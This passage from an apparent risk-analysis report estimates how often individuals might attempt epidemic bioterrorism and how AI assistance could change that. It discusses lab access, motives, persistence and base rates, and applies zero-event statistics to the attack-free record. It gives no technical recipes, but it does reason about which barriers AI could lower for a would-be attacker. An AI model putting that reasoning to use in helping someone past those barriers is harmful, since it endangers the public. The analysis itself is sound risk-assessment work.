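Nearly all of that gap comes from Montague's assumption that only one person in 100 could use a laboratory for long enough without anyone noticing. Sharkey makes no such deduction, and without it Montague's total would be 4,000 to 7,000. Montague is stricter about equipment and know-how, but his larger starting group roughly offsets this. The comparison is imperfect because Montague included industry. Sharkey did not, and thought that doing so could make his figure 1.5 to 3 times as high. If his figure were raised by that much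 and Montague's deduction were removed, the two would differ by a factor of roughly two to four.

Olvera reports that the experts disagreed about how hard one specialised step is and whether unauthorised work would go unnoticed. Judging by the arithmetic, the second disagreement seems to matter far more. The assumption about whether such work would go unnoticed also has the least evidence behind it, and its round figure of 1 in 100 could easily be 1 in 20 or 1 in 500.

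Montague also multiplies his requirements as though they were unrelated, but people with specialised know-how tend to work in laboratories with suitable equipment. If all of them did, the equipment requirement would exclude nobody and his estimate would rise tenfold, to 400–700. So his figure is probably too low even if each percentage is correct. Neither estimate covers anyone who equips a private laboratory.

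What the historical record shows depends on which of these numbers is right. If Sharkey is right, ten years without an epidemic attack represent 60,000 to 100,000 person-years (one person observed for one year) in which capable American academics did not carry one out, which is substantial evidence that very few of them want to. If Montague is right, the same decade contains only 400 to 700 person-years, and so few people could have attacked that their restraint is weak evidence of what a larger group would do.

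The estimates also suggest different roles for AI. If an AI system supplied all the specialised know-how to people who already met the other requirements, Sharkey's group would triple to between 20,000 and 30,000, while Montague's would grow tenfold but still number only 400 to 700. An AI model can't give someone a laboratory where no colleague will ask questions, so someone who accepts Montague's number should worry less about chatbots than about anything that makes private or automated laboratories more common.

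### Few people want mass death

The sceptic's other main explanation is that hardly anyone wants to kill indiscriminately on a huge scale. Political violence usually has a purpose, such as publicity, revenge or a change of policy. An epidemic would serve most of these purposes badly and would also kill the attacker's own side. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, neither of which spreads from person to person. COVID-19 showed every terrorist group what a contagious disease can do, but it does not appear to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

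The restraint of trained biologists also supports this view, but they may not be typical. Years of training could screen out impulsive and isolated people, making biologists less dangerous than the public. Righetti gives reasons to expect biologists to be more dangerous, since they are more aware that a biological attack is possible and more likely to succeed if they try one.

A few people do want mass death, and they have included doomsday cultists, some environmental extremists and some anti-natalists, who believe it is wrong to bring new people into existence. People Righetti consulted named Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the American recluse known as the Unabomber, as attackers who might have pursued viruses with access to modern biology. They also argued that lone actors have less reason to hold back, because they may have nobody they want to spare, while an organisation has members,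 sympathisers and a community it claims to defend.

Someone acting alone also lacks most of the help that a difficult project needs, which weakens this reply. According to research cited by Righetti, lone actors typically attempt simpler plots than groups do. The people with the fewest scruples about indiscriminate killing therefore tend to be among the least capable of it. This is reassuring as long as expertise has to come from colleagues, but much less so if AI can provide it.

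Desire and difficulty are also hard to separate, because few people plan something they believe to be impossible. Righetti contrasts someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success with someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance. The second person is surely more likely to begin, even if both feel the same hatred. Some of the apparent lack of desire in the record may therefore be a sensible response to poor odds, and it could change if the odds improved.

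The desire to carry out attacks also changes over time for other reasons. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and people without group connections carried out about half of them. A widely publicised biological attack, or heavy press coverage of the possibility, might produce imitators. Almost all of Righetti's experts considered the wish to cause an epidemic exceptionally rare, but several thought an attempt could plausibly happen once in a generation. That rate is consistent with the record, and it would matter if the necessary skills became easier to acquire.

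### Guns and bombs work better

Someone who does want to kill many people has easier ways to do it. The practitioners Olvera interviewed for a 2026 series consider biological weapons bad weapons. Attackers cannot control when a contagious disease spreads or whom it reaches, and they cannot vaccinate their own people without revealing the plan. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker to prepare and more predictable. The substitution argument is that attackers choose among weapons and almost always choose something other than a biological one.

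Terrorists' behaviour fits this well. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2019), in *Choose Your Weapon*, cite historians' observation that modern terrorists rely almost exclusively on the gun and the bomb. Using data on more than 350 organisations, they found that a group's choice between the two depends on its goals and size, which suggests that terrorists weigh practical considerations. The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism* suggests that the difficulty of unconventional weapons may explain terrorists' "operational conservatism". Justin Leopold-Cohen, replying to a reader of the Global Security Review article, compares the five deaths from the anthrax letters with the 86 people killed in Nice in 2016 by a man driving a truck, which is considerably easier to learn than microbiology.

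Even Breivik's case supports the argument. His bomb required much technical work and killed eight people, while his shooting attack the same day killed 69.

The main objection is that some attackers value the unusual features of biological weapons. In *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, Bale and Ackerman agree that explosives are easier and less risky for someone who wants to kill dozens or hundreds of people. But they consider psychological impact the most important reason for terrorists to use an unconventional weapon. People deeply fear invisible contamination, so an attack that killed a couple of dozen people this way might cause more terror than a conventional one that killed hundreds. Righetti adds that novelty itself could attract attackers. The attacks of September 2001 were also unprecedented, and al-Qaeda's leaders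 at first doubted the plan because of its scale and complexity.

The objection is convincing for biological attacks in general but less so for epidemics. Someone who wants to cause fear and make headlines can do so with a small amount of toxin, or with harmless powder and a threatening note. Most of the cases Carus confirmed were threats or hoaxes. The appeal of novelty is therefore a stronger reason to expect more hoaxes, threats and small attacks than an attempt to start a pandemic.

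A different exception matters more for epidemics. Guns and conventional bombs are not substitutes for someone who wants to kill hundreds of thousands of people. Bale and Ackerman conclude that such a person would almost certainly want a weapon of mass destruction, and that chemical and radiological weapons would not be enough. The substitution argument explains why ordinary terrorists ignore pathogens, but it does not apply to the few people who want an epidemic for its own sake. The risk from them depends on how rare they are and how often they fail.

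Olvera's conclusion that AI leaves the choice of weapon unchanged may not last either. A rifle already requires so little skill that AI can hardly make it easier to use, whereas AI has much more room to make biological weapons easier. The difference in difficulty may remain very large, though, and a large difference is enough for most attackers to prefer the rifle. Olvera's interviewees are experts on what laboratory work requires, but their experience gives them less insight into how terrorists choose their weapons.

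### Most people give up

A difficult project also requires persistence. Righetti estimated that of would-be attackers who work on a biological weapon for one month, about 32% would continue to three months, 16% to six, 8% to 12 and 4% to 24. The number still working halves each time the duration doubles. Righetti's text at one point starts the count at a month and a half, but the percentages only fit a start at one month.

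Righetti combined several indirect sources to estimate how long aspiring bioterrorists persist, because no one has followed a group of them to see when they quit. Past plots, mostly involving bombs, suggested that 46% to 58% of plotters continue for three months and 5% to 45% for a year. Specialists and experienced forecasters gave lower figures, about 35% for three months and 5% for a year. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The resulting estimates are wide, from 20% to 60% for three months and from 2% to 30% for a year.

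The evidence from past plots probably overstates persistence, because people who quit early rarely appear in the record. Long projects also give people more time to give themselves away. In studies that Righetti cites, 26% of lone actors revealed specific intentions about their attacks, and 76% leaked something under a broader definition. However, another study found an average of 1,900 days between lone actors' first preparatory act and their arrest, though it is unclear how much they did in that time.

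Persistence matters because success comes slowly. The median forecaster in Righetti's survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of completing the laboratory work after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. After adjusting for how many people quit, those who worked for at least a year made up 63% of the expected successes. Righetti concludes that AI would add a large amount of risk only if it helped people who would otherwise stop after three to six months, and that this is a demanding standard.

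That conclusion is reasonable if "large" means that many novices succeed, but a smaller change could still matter. Righetti estimates that about 1% of science graduates who tried would complete the laboratory work today. If AI helped only the 8% who last a year, and all of them succeeded, the overall success rate would rise from about 1% to 8%. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, but it shows that most people's lack of patience reduces the danger without removing it.

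AI could also reduce the patience required. Suppose eight of every 100 people who last a month on a year-long project finish it. If better advice cut the work to three months, 32 would finish, even if they were no more determined. Some might also become more determined, because people often quit when they are stuck, and an assistant that diagnosed each failure would remove one of the main reasons to stop. But confident, wrong advice could waste months of a novice's time and make quitting more likely.

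| Explanation for rarity | Could AI weaken it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of practical skill | Yes, by explaining techniques and diagnosing failures | Manual skill, team knowledge and the ability to recognise bad advice |
| Lack of unsupervised laboratory access | Hardly, through advice alone; more if automated laboratories spread | Supervision by colleagues and the need for physical supplies |
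| Few people want mass death | Indirectly, by making an attack seem achievable | The rarity of the wish itself |
| Other weapons are easier and more controllable | Partly, by narrowing the difference in difficulty | The inability to aim or control an epidemic |
| Most people give up | Yes, by shortening the work and reducing frustration | Boredom, fear of arrest and changes of heart |

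## What a run of years without an attack can prove

Whatever has kept people from carrying out epidemic attacks, the years without one are evidence about how often to expect them. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 40 times without a death still cannot tell the next patient that the risk is zero. The surgeon's estimate should depend on the number of operations, just as an estimate of the risk of an attack should depend on the number of years without one.

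### The rule of three

Suppose attacks occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then exp(−rn), where exp is the exponential function. A high rate makes a long quiet period a remarkable coincidence. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible, statisticians usually look for the one that would have made the silence only 5% likely:

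exp(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n years, the 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is about 3 divided by n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon with 40 operations and no deaths can be fairly confident that the death rate is below 7.5%.

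The historical record contains no epidemic attack between 1970 and 2019. Fifty years without an attack give an upper limit of 3/50, or 6% a year, which is about one attack every 17 years. The public has had chatbots for only four years, so the limit for that period is 3/4, or 0.75 attacks a year. Even if AI had raised the average rate to that level, there would still have been a 1-in-20 chance of seeing no attacks so far. If the count starts in spring 2025, when a model first outscored most expert virologists on a troubleshooting test, the limit rises to nearly two attacks a year.

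Eypasch and colleagues recommend the formula only for more than 30 observations, so four years is too few. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests dividing 3 by n + 1.7 instead of n, which gives an upper limit of 53% on the yearly probability after four years. This agrees with the simple formula, because an average of 0.75 attacks a year means a 53% chance of at least one in any given year. For fifty years, the correction only lowers the limit from 6% to 5.8%.

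### Best guesses

A limit of 6% is compatible with a true rate of 3%, 0.1% or one in a million. People who quote the rule of three as an estimate therefore exaggerate the risk, and the exaggeration grows when they multiply several such limits together, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose an attack has two difficult stages and nobody has succeeded at either in 30 tries at each. The limit for each stage is 10%. If both true rates were that high, the chance of seeing no successes at either stage would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, so multiplying the limits gives a much more pessimistic answer than a 95% limit should.

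Two older methods give a best guess of the yearly probability. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the record. After s events in n years, the estimated chance of an event next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/(n + 2) with no events. The Jeffreys prior starts with more weight on probabilities close to 0 or 1. Its estimate is (s + ½)/(n + 1), or 1/(2n + 2) with no events.

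| Method | What it gives | After 50 quiet years | After 4 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 95% upper limit on the yearly rate | 6% | 75% |
| Laplace | Estimated chance of an attack next year | 1.9% | 17% |
| Jeffreys | Estimated chance of an attack next year | 1.0% | 10% |

After fifty years the two estimates still differ by a factor of two, although both use the same data. After four years neither is of much use. Laplace's method starts by assuming a 50% chance of an attack each year, and four observations are too few to outweigh that strange assumption. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting 48 months without an attack instead of four years raises Laplace's estimate from 17% to about 20%.

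*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* sensibly concludes that analysts should build what they already know into their starting assumption, or prior, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative." Analysts often choose a supposedly neutral prior, or an upper limit, to be cautious, but this can backfire when somebody uses the number to make a decision. For example, a health ministry that planned for a 17% yearly chance of an epidemic attack might take money from defences against natural epidemics, which are far better documented.

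Adding four years without an attack to the fifty years before chatbots lowers the Jeffreys estimate of the annual probability of an attack from 0.98% to 0.91%. But this calculation assumes that the probability was the same before and after ChatGPT, which is what sceptics and their opponents disagree about. A fairer test is to compare how well the four years without an attack are predicted by a specific claim that AI has raised the rate and by the rival claim that it has not.

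### Two rates that four years cannot tell apart

Such a test uses the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Here the first hypothesis is a yearly rate of 0.15%, and the second is 1.05%, seven times as high. These are Righetti's central estimates for epidemic attacks by lone actors, without and with a large increase in AI's abilities.

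If the attack rate is 0.15% a year, the chance of four years without an attack is exp(−0.006), or 0.994. At 1.05% a year, it is exp(−0.042), or 0.959. The ratio of these is a Bayes factor of about 1.04 in favour of the lower rate.

That factor barely changes the probabilities. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in late 2022 should now give the lower one a 51% probability, and someone who was 90% sure of the higher rate should still be 89.7% sure. Counting all four years is also generous. If models were too weak to matter before spring 2025, only the time since then is relevant, and the factor falls to about 1.01.

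Each further year without an attack adds little evidence. The two rates differ by 0.009 a year, so the Bayes factor after n years without an attack is exp(0.009n). It reaches 2 after 77 years. A factor of 20, which many statisticians would accept as strong evidence, takes ln(20)/0.009, or about 333 years.

The difference between the rates still matters. If an epidemic attack killed a million people, the lower rate would mean 1,500 expected deaths a year and the higher one 10,500. A government would probably want to know about the extra 9,000, but it can't detect them from the absence of attacks so far. For the same reason, four years without an attack are very weak evidence that AI companies' safeguards have prevented any.

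### Forecasts that silence does count against

Sceptics have a much stronger case against people who expected frequent attacks. The table shows how often a run of years without an attack would occur at various average attack rates. The last column gives the number of attack-free years needed for a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of the 0.15% rate.

| Average yearly rate | Chance of 4 quiet years | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 50 quiet years | Years to reach a factor of 20 |
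|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.93 | – |
| 1.05% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 333 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 62 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.14 | under 0.0001 | 15 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.0006 | under 0.0001 | 4 |

Four years without an attack refute, about as strongly as statistics can, any prediction made in 2022 that chatbots would soon bring an epidemic attack almost every year. They are also some evidence against a prediction of one attack every five years, because four such years are 2.2 times as likely if the annual rate is 0.15%. Ten years without an attack would be 7.3 times as likely. Sceptics can reasonably think less of the people who made the most alarming forecasts.

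They should not lower it too quickly, however. In a 2005 survey by the office of the American senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Even if that figure was exactly right, there was a 50% chance of five quiet years, so five quiet years could favour a forecast that ruled an attack out completely by a factor of only two. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, writes more generally in a report that Righetti also cites that checking predictions of rare events against the past adds little information.

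Attempts and failed plots are a better source of early evidence because they are much more common. START's database records about four biological plots and attacks a year between 1990 and 2020. At that rate, we would expect 16 in four years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 9 million. If no plots or attacks had been recorded after 2022, something would clearly have changed, either in the world or in the reporting.

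Counting plots could also reveal an increase. Suppose one person believes that AI has doubled the number of plots to eight a year, while another believes it has made no difference. Over four years, the first expects 32 plots and the second expects 16. A count of 16 would favour the second person's view by about 136 to 1. The same four years without an epidemic give a factor of only 1.04.

Counting attempts has practical difficulties. A low count for 2025 might only be incomplete. AI could also make attempts more successful without making them more numerous, and a count of plots would miss this. A rise could mean more poisoners but no more attempts at anything worse. Even so, anyone looking for an early sign of whether AI is changing the risk should spend far more time studying attempts than the absence of epidemics.

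### When conditions change

The rule of three, Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate all assume that the future will resemble the past. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives an example where this assumption failed. By 1864 the United States had had presidents for 75 years, and none had been killed in office. A forecaster who relied on history alone would have expected no such killings in the next 40 years. Assassins then killed Abraham Lincoln in 1865, James Garfield in 1881 and William McKinley in 1901.

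The rule of three would have given a better forecast. Its upper limit of 3/75, or 4% a year, implies 1.6 expected deaths in 40 years, and at that rate the chance of three or more is about one in five. Some of the forecaster's error therefore came from assuming that the rate was zero because no president had yet been killed. Three deaths are too few to tell whether the rest of the error was bad luck or the country had become more dangerous for presidents.

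Natural epidemics provide a larger sample. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. The yearly number varied ninefold, with clear trends over time. The paper estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has ranged from 0.27% to 1.9% since 1600. The expected interval between such epidemics was about 91 years when that influenza arrived and is about 400 years today. A standard calculation that assumes a constant rate gives 235 years, which understates the risk in 1918 and overstates it now.

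The risk of an epidemic attack could have grown for decades without one occurring, which weakens the popular sceptical argument that biological tools have long been spreading without causing one. Suppose the yearly rate was 0.1% in the 1970s and doubled every decade, reaching 1.6% in the 2010s. The expected number of attacks over those fifty years would be only 0.31, and the chance of seeing none would be 73%. The absence of attacks is also compatible with a risk that never grew, so other evidence is needed to tell whether it did.

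The number of people able to carry out an attack may be the condition that AI changes most. The rule of three can be applied to person-years as well as years. On Matt Sharkey's estimate of how many American academics could already do the work, ten years without an epidemic attack amount to 60,000 to 100,000 person-years, which gives an upper limit of 30 to 50 attacks per million person-years. For 10,000 people, the top of his range, a limit of 30 per million means at most 0.3 attacks a year. If AI gave the same abilities to a million people, the same limit would allow 30 attacks a year. Nobody expects that many, but only because of what they believe about motives and difficulty, since the record of a few thousand academics does not rule it out.

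The rule of three also assumes that attacks are independent. The 2014 discussion cites research in which terrorist attacks cluster, with each one making another more likely for a while. Clustering makes long quiet periods more common for the same average rate. If attacks average one every ten years and occur singly, the chance of a quiet decade is 37%. If they come in bursts of five, with a burst every fifty years on average, it is 82%. The rule of three then puts an upper limit on the number of bursts, not of attacks, and one widely publicised success could be followed by several imitations.

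### Heavy tails

Even if we knew the attack rate exactly, we would not know how much damage to expect. Terrorism and epidemics are both heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events cause most of the total harm. Measuring a thousand adults gives a very good estimate of average height, and one more person will barely change it, but when a harm is heavy-tailed, the next event can be larger than all the previous ones combined.

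The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about six times as many as the next deadliest event in the terrorism data used in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013). To test whether an attack of that size was a statistical outlier, Clauset and Woodard took 13,274 deadly events from 1968 to 2007, removed the New York attack and repeatedly drew random samples from the rest. For each sample, they fitted a curve to the events that killed at least ten or so people, then used it to calculate the chance that forty years of terrorism would include at least one attack as deadly as the one in New York.

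The estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, depending mainly on the type of curve. Using only data up to 1998 gave similar results. An analyst in the late 1990s could therefore have used the pattern of smaller attacks alone to assign a substantial probability to an attack much worse than any on record. That no such attack had yet happened was no reason to treat one as practically impossible.

Future risk is harder to estimate. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4–12% chance of another attack on that scale if terrorists carried out about 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if they carried out 2,000, and 64–94% if they carried out 10,000. The forecast varied much more with the assumed number of attacks than with the choice of statistical curve. Clauset and Woodard also say it would be foolish to believe too strongly in their assumption that the underlying process stays the same.

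Clauset and Woodard's method works poorly for epidemic attacks. Conventional terrorism has produced thousands of deadly events of many sizes, so a curve fitted to them can be extended a short way. Biological terrorism has caused nine recorded deaths in fifty years, while an epidemic attack by definition kills more than 10,000 people. Contagion also works differently from poisoning or posting anthrax, so there is little reason to expect one curve to cover both. Their results do give sceptics some support, because although unconventional weapons have a heavier tail than guns and explosives, chemical and biological attacks have been so rare at every size that their rarity outweighs it.

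The expected harm can still be much larger than the historical average of about 0.2 deaths a year. Suppose there was also a 0.15% chance each year of an attack that would kill a million people. The expected toll would then be about 1,500 deaths a year, thousands of times the historical average, but there would be a 93% chance of fifty years passing without such an attack. Averaging past deaths would therefore almost always give the wrong answer, even if every death was counted correctly.

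Past epidemics partly show how large the rare events can be. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for nearly two-fifths of all the deaths, and without it the mean would fall to about 3 million.

Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the tail follows a power law in which the probability of an epidemic falls so slowly with its size that, taken literally, the average toll is infinite. No epidemic can kill more people than exist, so they capped the curve at the world's population, which raised the estimated mean from 4.9 million to 7 million. They infer that the simple average understates the risk, and that it makes no sense to compare epidemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, where the yearly toll is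 fairly steady. However, their main estimate, the number that determines whether the average is infinite, is not very precise. It was 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Any value above 1 implies an infinite average, but the error is large enough that the data are also compatible with a finite one.

Álvaro Corral, a mathematician in Barcelona, disputed the power law twice. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he fitted a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, to the same epidemics. He then ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on data simulated from this curve and got results indistinguishable from those for the real epidemics. The power law fitted about as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, with more than about 350,000 deaths each. When he included smaller ones, the log-normal fitted significantly better.

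Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, added that the historical list is very incomplete. It has only one epidemic, the Black Death, between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and 1485, but about one every two years since 2000. There were surely more epidemics in the Middle Ages, but nobody recorded usable death tolls for them. Corral repeated the analysis for 1485 to 2000, where the record is more even, and got much the same curves. He took this to mean that the shorter list is about as incomplete as the full one.

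Corral is right that 72 patchy observations cannot settle the shape of the tail, but his alternative, the log-normal curve, is heavy-tailed too. A rough calculation from his fitted values, ignoring anything larger than the world's population, gives a mean of about 11 million deaths, which is more than twice the average in the record and higher than Cirillo and Taleb's own estimate. Marani and colleagues, using a separate and larger dataset and measuring deaths per year relative to population, also found a slowly falling tail. The curves differ for the most extreme epidemics, but under all of them the historical average is a poor guide to how deadly the next large epidemic could be.

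These are natural epidemics, so they are evidence of what contagion can do once it has started, but not of how often someone will start it deliberately. A released pathogen might fail to spread, and an attacker might pick one that does less harm than the worst natural pathogens. Heavy tails are a reason to multiply the probability of an attack by a realistic range of death tolls, but multiplying the rule-of-three limit by the worst imaginable toll would combine two pessimistic assumptions.

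### The anthropic shadow

A more philosophical objection applies to catastrophes that would have left nobody to study them. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, argued that people who estimate catastrophic risks from the Earth's past will tend to be overconfident. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed the argument for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars in *Anthropic Shadow*, where "anthropic" refers to the conditions for observers to exist, not the AI company. They argued that the frequencies of such events look systematically too low because no one can find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented their existence.

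Their best-known example is a supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting in each period and a 10% chance that humanity survives an eruption. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reconstructs the calculation. If p is the chance of an eruption and q is the chance of surviving one, then the chance of an eruption in a period that humanity is known to have survived is

pq / (1 − p + pq)

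With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. Survivors would typically see eruptions in one period out of 11, although the true chance is one in two. The record would seem to understate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He imagines a man who repeatedly flips a coin of unknown bias while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but this time it never does. Its silence suggests that there were few heads, but the man has counted the heads himself, so the silence gives him no further information about the coin. Someone who has counted the eruptions in the geological record is in the same position. Humanity's long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, but given that survival, the observed frequency suggests a higher true rate. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency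 is a reasonable estimate.

One objection is that the man would exist whether or not the dog barked, whereas there would be no geologist if an eruption had wiped out humanity. Thomas answers by imagining an observer on Mars who studies the Earth's history and could have seen humanity die out. She and the geologist know the same facts about the eruptions, so he thinks they should reach the same estimate. He acknowledges that his argument depends on disputed views about how people should reason about their own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that the simple historical method is probably fine. It acknowledges a high chance of having missed something, because many clever people accept the original argument.

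The dispute hardly matters for epidemic attacks, because almost all of them would leave plenty of survivors. Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, the formula implies that the true rate is at most 1/q times the recorded rate. If one epidemic attack in 100 would end humanity, q is 0.99 and the correction is about 1%, so a rate of 0.15% a year would become 0.1515%. COVID-19 killed many millions of people, but billions survived. If someone had caused a comparable epidemic in 1985, historians today would know about the epidemic, even if they still disagreed about who started it.

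## How often individuals misuse other dangerous technologies

An analyst can estimate the rate of an event that has never happened from the rate of similar events. For example, a town opening its first climbing wall can forecast injuries by multiplying the number of injuries per visit at other towns' walls by the number of visits it expects. The forecast would be much higher if the town used the injury rate for mountaineering instead.

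An analyst can estimate how often individuals will attempt a new kind of attack by borrowing the rate of an older kind. The analyst picks a type of violence with a known history as the reference class, counts the cases and divides by the person-years in which people could have committed it. They then adjust the rate for whether the new act seems likely to be rarer or more common, and multiply it by the number of people who could attempt it. The types of violence most like the new act usually have so few cases that one doubtful case can change the rate a lot, while types with many cases resemble it less. The choice of reference class can therefore affect the estimate more than any later step.

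### How many people would try

Righetti used this method to estimate how many people would try to cause an epidemic, counting only those who would make a serious, sustained effort for at least a month. This excludes people who would merely tell a pollster that a pandemic might be good for the planet, and people who would start one only if somebody else had done the work. All of the estimates are hundreds of times lower than the US murder rate, which is about 50 to 80 per million people each year, but they differ from one another by a factor of up to 5,000.

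Righetti estimated a rate of 0.01 attempts per million person-years from past weapons cases. Individuals pursued a biological agent in 48 cases between 1993 and 2024, and 13 of these involved something other than a toxin. At least half of the people whose education is known had a degree, so Righetti counted six or seven of the 13 as graduates. Dividing that number by 21 million people with science degrees over 30 years gives roughly the estimated rate. Righetti again assumed that unrecorded attempts offset the people who would not have wanted an epidemic. The cases come from around the world, while the 21 million appear to be Americans, which would make the rate too high.

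A stricter count gives a lower rate. Rose Hadshar reviewed organisations that had pursued unconventional weapons and judged which of them would have wanted an epidemic. Hadshar counted about 2.5 cases since 1970, or 0.002 per million person-years. The only strong case was Aum Shinrikyo, which Righetti's own definition of a lone actor excludes. The possible cases included al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Because these are all groups, they are a questionable guide to how often individuals would try.

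Righetti based the estimate of 0.1 on the rates of other kinds of violence. Righetti thought epidemic attempts were probably more than ten times rarer than assassination plots, mass shootings, serial killings or pilot suicides, but also worried that databases miss many attempts. As a compromise, Righetti assumed that people attempt to cause epidemics about as often as Americans are publicly known to plot against their president (32 plots per 400 million person-years, according to the main text).

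That figure seems to be a mistake. The appendix uses the same 32 plots since the Second World War and an average of 175 million American adults, and gives a rate of one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, because 175 million adults over 75 years make about 13 billion person-years. The correct rate is about 0.0025 per million person-years, 32 times lower than the main text's figure. The higher figure is also implausible because, at 0.1 per million, attempts to cause an epidemic would be more common than mass shootings. The United States had 845 mass shootings between 1976 and 2018, or 0.08 per million person-years, including 158 in public, or 0.015 per million.

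The lowest estimates come from counting people with extreme beliefs. Righetti considered three outlooks whose most extreme forms could justify an epidemic: apocalyptic religion, hatred of humanity and radical environmentalism. He used the sizes of online communities to estimate that about 330,000 Americans hold some version of them. Polls on other causes suggest that 2–8% of believers accept violence, and Righetti allowed for a higher share among people with such unusual views, which gives about 27,000 extremists. Between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of them might act violently in a given year, and 10–50% of those might choose an epidemic. With middle values throughout, the United States would see one attempt every ten years, or 0.0005 per million person-years.

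The full range is 0.00002 to 0.01. Righetti treats it as a lower bound because people also kill for other ideologies or for no ideology at all. But each step in the estimate is a guess, and the first assumes that people who join a forum about the end of the world mean what they post.

The table applies each rate to 20 million science graduates.

| Basis | Attempts per million person-years | Attempts by 20 million people |
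|---|---|---|
| Assassination plots, as in the main text | 0.1 | 2 a year |
| Rate for science graduates in Righetti's model | 0.03 | 1 every 20 months |
| Past weapons cases | 0.01 | 1 every 5 years |
| Assassination plots, corrected | 0.0025 | 1 every 20 years |
| Overall estimate in the appendix | 0.001 | 1 every 50 years |
| Extreme beliefs, middle estimate | 0.0005 | 1 every 100 years |
| Extreme beliefs, lowest estimate | 0.00002 | 1 every 2,500 years |

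Righetti's full risk model uses a rate of 0.03 for science graduates and 0.3 for biologists with PhDs. The rate for graduates is 30 times the appendix's overall estimate and implies 18 attempts in 30 years, whereas Righetti's historical count includes only two plausible cases. Hidden attempts could explain the gap if they are as common as some experts believe hidden ricin attempts are. But the known cases alone support a rate between 0.001 and 0.01, and a higher rate is justified only if we are confident that unrecorded attempts took place.

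### Pilots who crash airliners

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because they already have the means to kill a hundred or more people, so how often they do so depends mainly on how many want to. *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi, 2016) covers medical and aviation records up to April 2015 and lists six cases in which an airline pilot apparently crashed a passenger flight on purpose. The first was in Japan in 1982, 30 years after passenger jets entered service, and killed 24 people. The six crashes killed 572 people, although three were only probably deliberate.

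Righetti also counts six attempts between 1970 and 2024. Assuming 333,000 commercial pilots throughout that period, this is one attempt per 3 million pilot-years, or 0.33 per million. The true rate is probably higher, because there were fewer pilots in the 1970s. Kenedi says American investigators seem to identify suicide only when the evidence is indisputable, so the known cases are a minimum.

A count of deliberate crashes can stay uncertain for years. An Air India crash in June 2025 killed 260 people. Thirteen months later, investigators had found no defect in the locking mechanism of the fuel switches but had not published their final report, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch of 2025 crashed plane* (2026). The crash does not belong in a count of deliberate acts until they establish a cause. Counts of deaths also miss failed attempts. Pajhwok Afghan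 News' *Flydubai co-pilot attacked captain with crash axe* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates' attorney-general found that a co-pilot had attacked his captain and tried to take control of the aircraft. The plane landed safely in Saudi Arabia.

If biologists capable of making a dangerous virus used their skills to kill at the same rate as airline pilots, the 6,000 to 10,000 such people in Matt Sharkey's estimate would together carry out one attack every 300 to 500 years. Several decades without an attack therefore do not show that biologists are less dangerous than pilots. If AI gave a million people the same ability, the pilots' rate would mean an attack every three years, and a rate ten times lower would mean one every 30 years.

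The comparison with pilots probably overstates the danger from biologists. A pilot can act on an impulse within minutes, but making a virus takes months, and most people would change their minds in that time. Many of the pilots also seem to have mainly wanted to die, which does not require making a virus.

### Vehicles driven into crowds

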